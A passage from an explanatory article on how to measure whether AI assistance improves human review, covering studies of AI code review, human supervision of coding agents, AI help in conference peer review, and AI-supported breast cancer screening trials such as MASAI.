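Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues than those without an AI review, but found no more of the planted ones. GPT-4 alone had found an average of 42% of the planted issues. If the developers had searched as thoroughly as people did without help, and had missed different issues from GPT-4, they would together have found roughly 70%. They seem to have mostly stayed with what GPT-4 had pointed out. Their comments covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for the developers without an AI review. Two outside developers rated the additional issues GPT-4 raised as less severe than the planted ones.

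In this experiment, people found as many planted issues with GPT-4's review as without it, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far in describing the result as showing that AI reviews are counterproductive. The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. According to the paper's statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue with GPT-4's review could be anywhere from half to twice the odds without it. Someone who finds 50% of the issues alone could therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 67% with the review.

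Participants kept nearly everything in the flawless reviews, which is encouraging for better assistants. But those reviews contained no false claims, so someone who accepted every comment without reading the code would have done equally well. There was also no sign that participants saved time. Both average times were higher with an AI review, probably because people had to read and check the comments, though the differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after people have done their own, but they did not test this order.

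Companies can run much larger trials in their own review systems. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024. When a reviewer commented on a colleague's code, GPT-4o wrote a patch to resolve the comment. In the first trial, code changes spent 5.5% longer in review when reviewers could see these patches. The patches were meant to save the code's author time, but reviewers were checking them too. For the second trial, the researchers collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, and the difference was 0.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

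A study of authors alone would have missed the extra time reviewers spent. That checking may have kept some bad patches out of the code. The trials measured time but not how many defects got past review, so it's unclear whether hiding the patches removed wasted effort or useful scrutiny.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment in which practising developers used two assistants, one that led the review and one that answered questions. The experiment examined how developers perceived and used the assistants, which is helpful for designing such tools, but it didn't measure how much the assistants improved their reviews.

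*Echoes of AI* (2025) studied writing code rather than reviewing it, but its outcome measure is more useful. In this randomised trial, developers worked on code with or without AI, and other developers then modified the result by hand. The time these modifications took did not differ reliably between the two groups. A trial of review could add the same second stage by giving approved code to new developers and recording the defects they run into.

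### Supervising coding agents

Programmers now also review the work of *agents*, AI systems that edit files and run code on their own. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how often defects get past the person supervising the agent. In a laboratory, 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read, edit and test its code or ask it questions. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a *silent defect*, which passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

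People handed over 43 of the 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they resolved the defect. Python skill seemed to matter, since beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

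In this study, the amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish people who resolved a defect from those who missed it, which suggests that activity logs are a poor way for a company to judge how carefully people review. If anything, the successful people typed for less of the time, presumably because they were reading and thinking. People's own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, these ratings were almost a point higher, out of 5, for the task where they succeeded.

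After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% before this feedback to 51% afterwards. Practice could explain some of the rise, since there was no comparison group without feedback. At work, people may not find out about a missed defect for months, if ever.

Visible failures may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it may not hold up. If it does, occasional planted errors would do little to keep reviewers alert.

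Four of the six tasks contained a defect, probably a far higher rate than participants would see in ordinary use, so they may have been unusually suspicious. The study also had no group with a separate assistant to help check the agent's code, so it doesn't measure uplift. It does provide a baseline that such an assistant would have to improve on.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents as they run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers already do some of this, starting as early as configuration and planning. A trial that counts errors only among finished outputs would miss the benefit of assistance that prevents errors at these earlier stages. It can avoid this by counting escaped defects per task given to the agent.

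### Conference peer review

Two AI conferences have tested AI assistance on real submissions. Both tests involved human-written papers or reviews rather than AI outputs, but they show the difference between deploying an assistant and measuring its effect.

At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers that reached full review received an AI review as well as human ones. The organisers tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference, into which a language model had inserted 783 errors. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% when the same model wrote a review from a single prompt. The organisers also collected 5,834 survey responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones.

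*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that 13.8% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. Every paper got an AI review, so these answers can't be checked against decisions made without one. People may not notice an influence, and the survey was voluntary. Even if the 13.8% figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. If the organisers had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of papers, they could at least have measured how much it affected acceptance.

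In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a trial with a control group at the ICLR 2025 conference. They tested an assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, that commented on reviews. It pointed out vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the submitted paper already answered. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see its feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

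The researchers randomly assigned papers to three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive feedback. If feedback to one reviewer affects the others on the same paper, untreated reviews in the half group should differ from reviews in the group with no feedback. The main analysis combines these two kinds of untreated review, so it doesn't test for this spillover. A reviewer with several papers could also carry advice from one review to the next, which comparing the two groups would not fully reveal.

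Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the assistant because the 26.6% excludes reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that received none, mostly because they were already well written. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all the selected reviews, so feedback still led to many more updates.

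It is harder to show that the reviews got better. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases, but in all 100 the reviewer had adopted most of the feedback. The feedback had little or no effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, and the difference was not statistically significant.

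A clear change in the acceptance rate would not have established uplift either, since nobody knows for certain which papers deserve acceptance. The choice of papers could also improve or worsen without changing the overall rate. Thakkar and colleagues mention an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Repeating that experiment with and without an assistant would show whether the assistant makes decisions more consistent, although consistent decisions can still be wrong.

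### Breast screening

Trials in breast screening are further along because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. *Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening, are the medical counterpart of escaped defects.

Researchers can first test the software without changing anyone's care. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers. Two radiologists checked whether the system had marked the right place. This kind of test can show what the software would have flagged, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on it.

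*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares several systems on Norwegian data using AUC, the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. The systems all scored between 0.92 and 0.93. The paper suggests that accuracy may have reached a plateau and that the remaining challenge is how best to combine AI with radiologists.

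In some studies, many radiologists judge the same mammograms with and without AI. These studies measure what radiologists do with the software's marks, but they need far more cancers than screening normally produces. At a typical rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a random set of 200 mammograms would contain about one. The radiologists also know they are being tested and soon notice that cancer is common in the study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes their usual work as reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

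The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in ordinary screening by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

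| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described as "fewer missed cancer cases". But the difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. Confirming a true reduction of 12% with 80% power would require nearly 1.2 million women.

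The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. They might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them earlier could help, or they might never have caused harm. Most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel considers a sign of real benefit.

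The trial also shows that the software's results when tested alone can be far from its effect in practice. In the Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms from women who later had interval cancers, but in the trial, interval cancers fell by only about 12%. A high score is only a reason to look more closely, and judging from the reduction in reading, roughly one woman in eight got the highest score, and very few of them had cancer.

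MASAI randomised women, so it corresponds to assignment by item. If the same radiologists read mammograms from both groups, what they learned from the software's marks may have changed how they read mammograms without it. The trial also can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending high-risk mammograms to two radiologists.

MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results, and the software changed in that time. In the Norwegian comparison, the newer version gives its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but it doesn't give that score to any more of the interval cancers. It is unclear whether radiologists would do better with the newer version than the radiologists in MASAI did. When the final results came out, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* called MASAI the only randomised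 trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI from influencing radiologists' first impressions, though it was not randomised. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading but did not reduce the radiologists' initial reading. Tufano and colleagues recommend a similar order for code, in which people review first and the AI adds what they missed.
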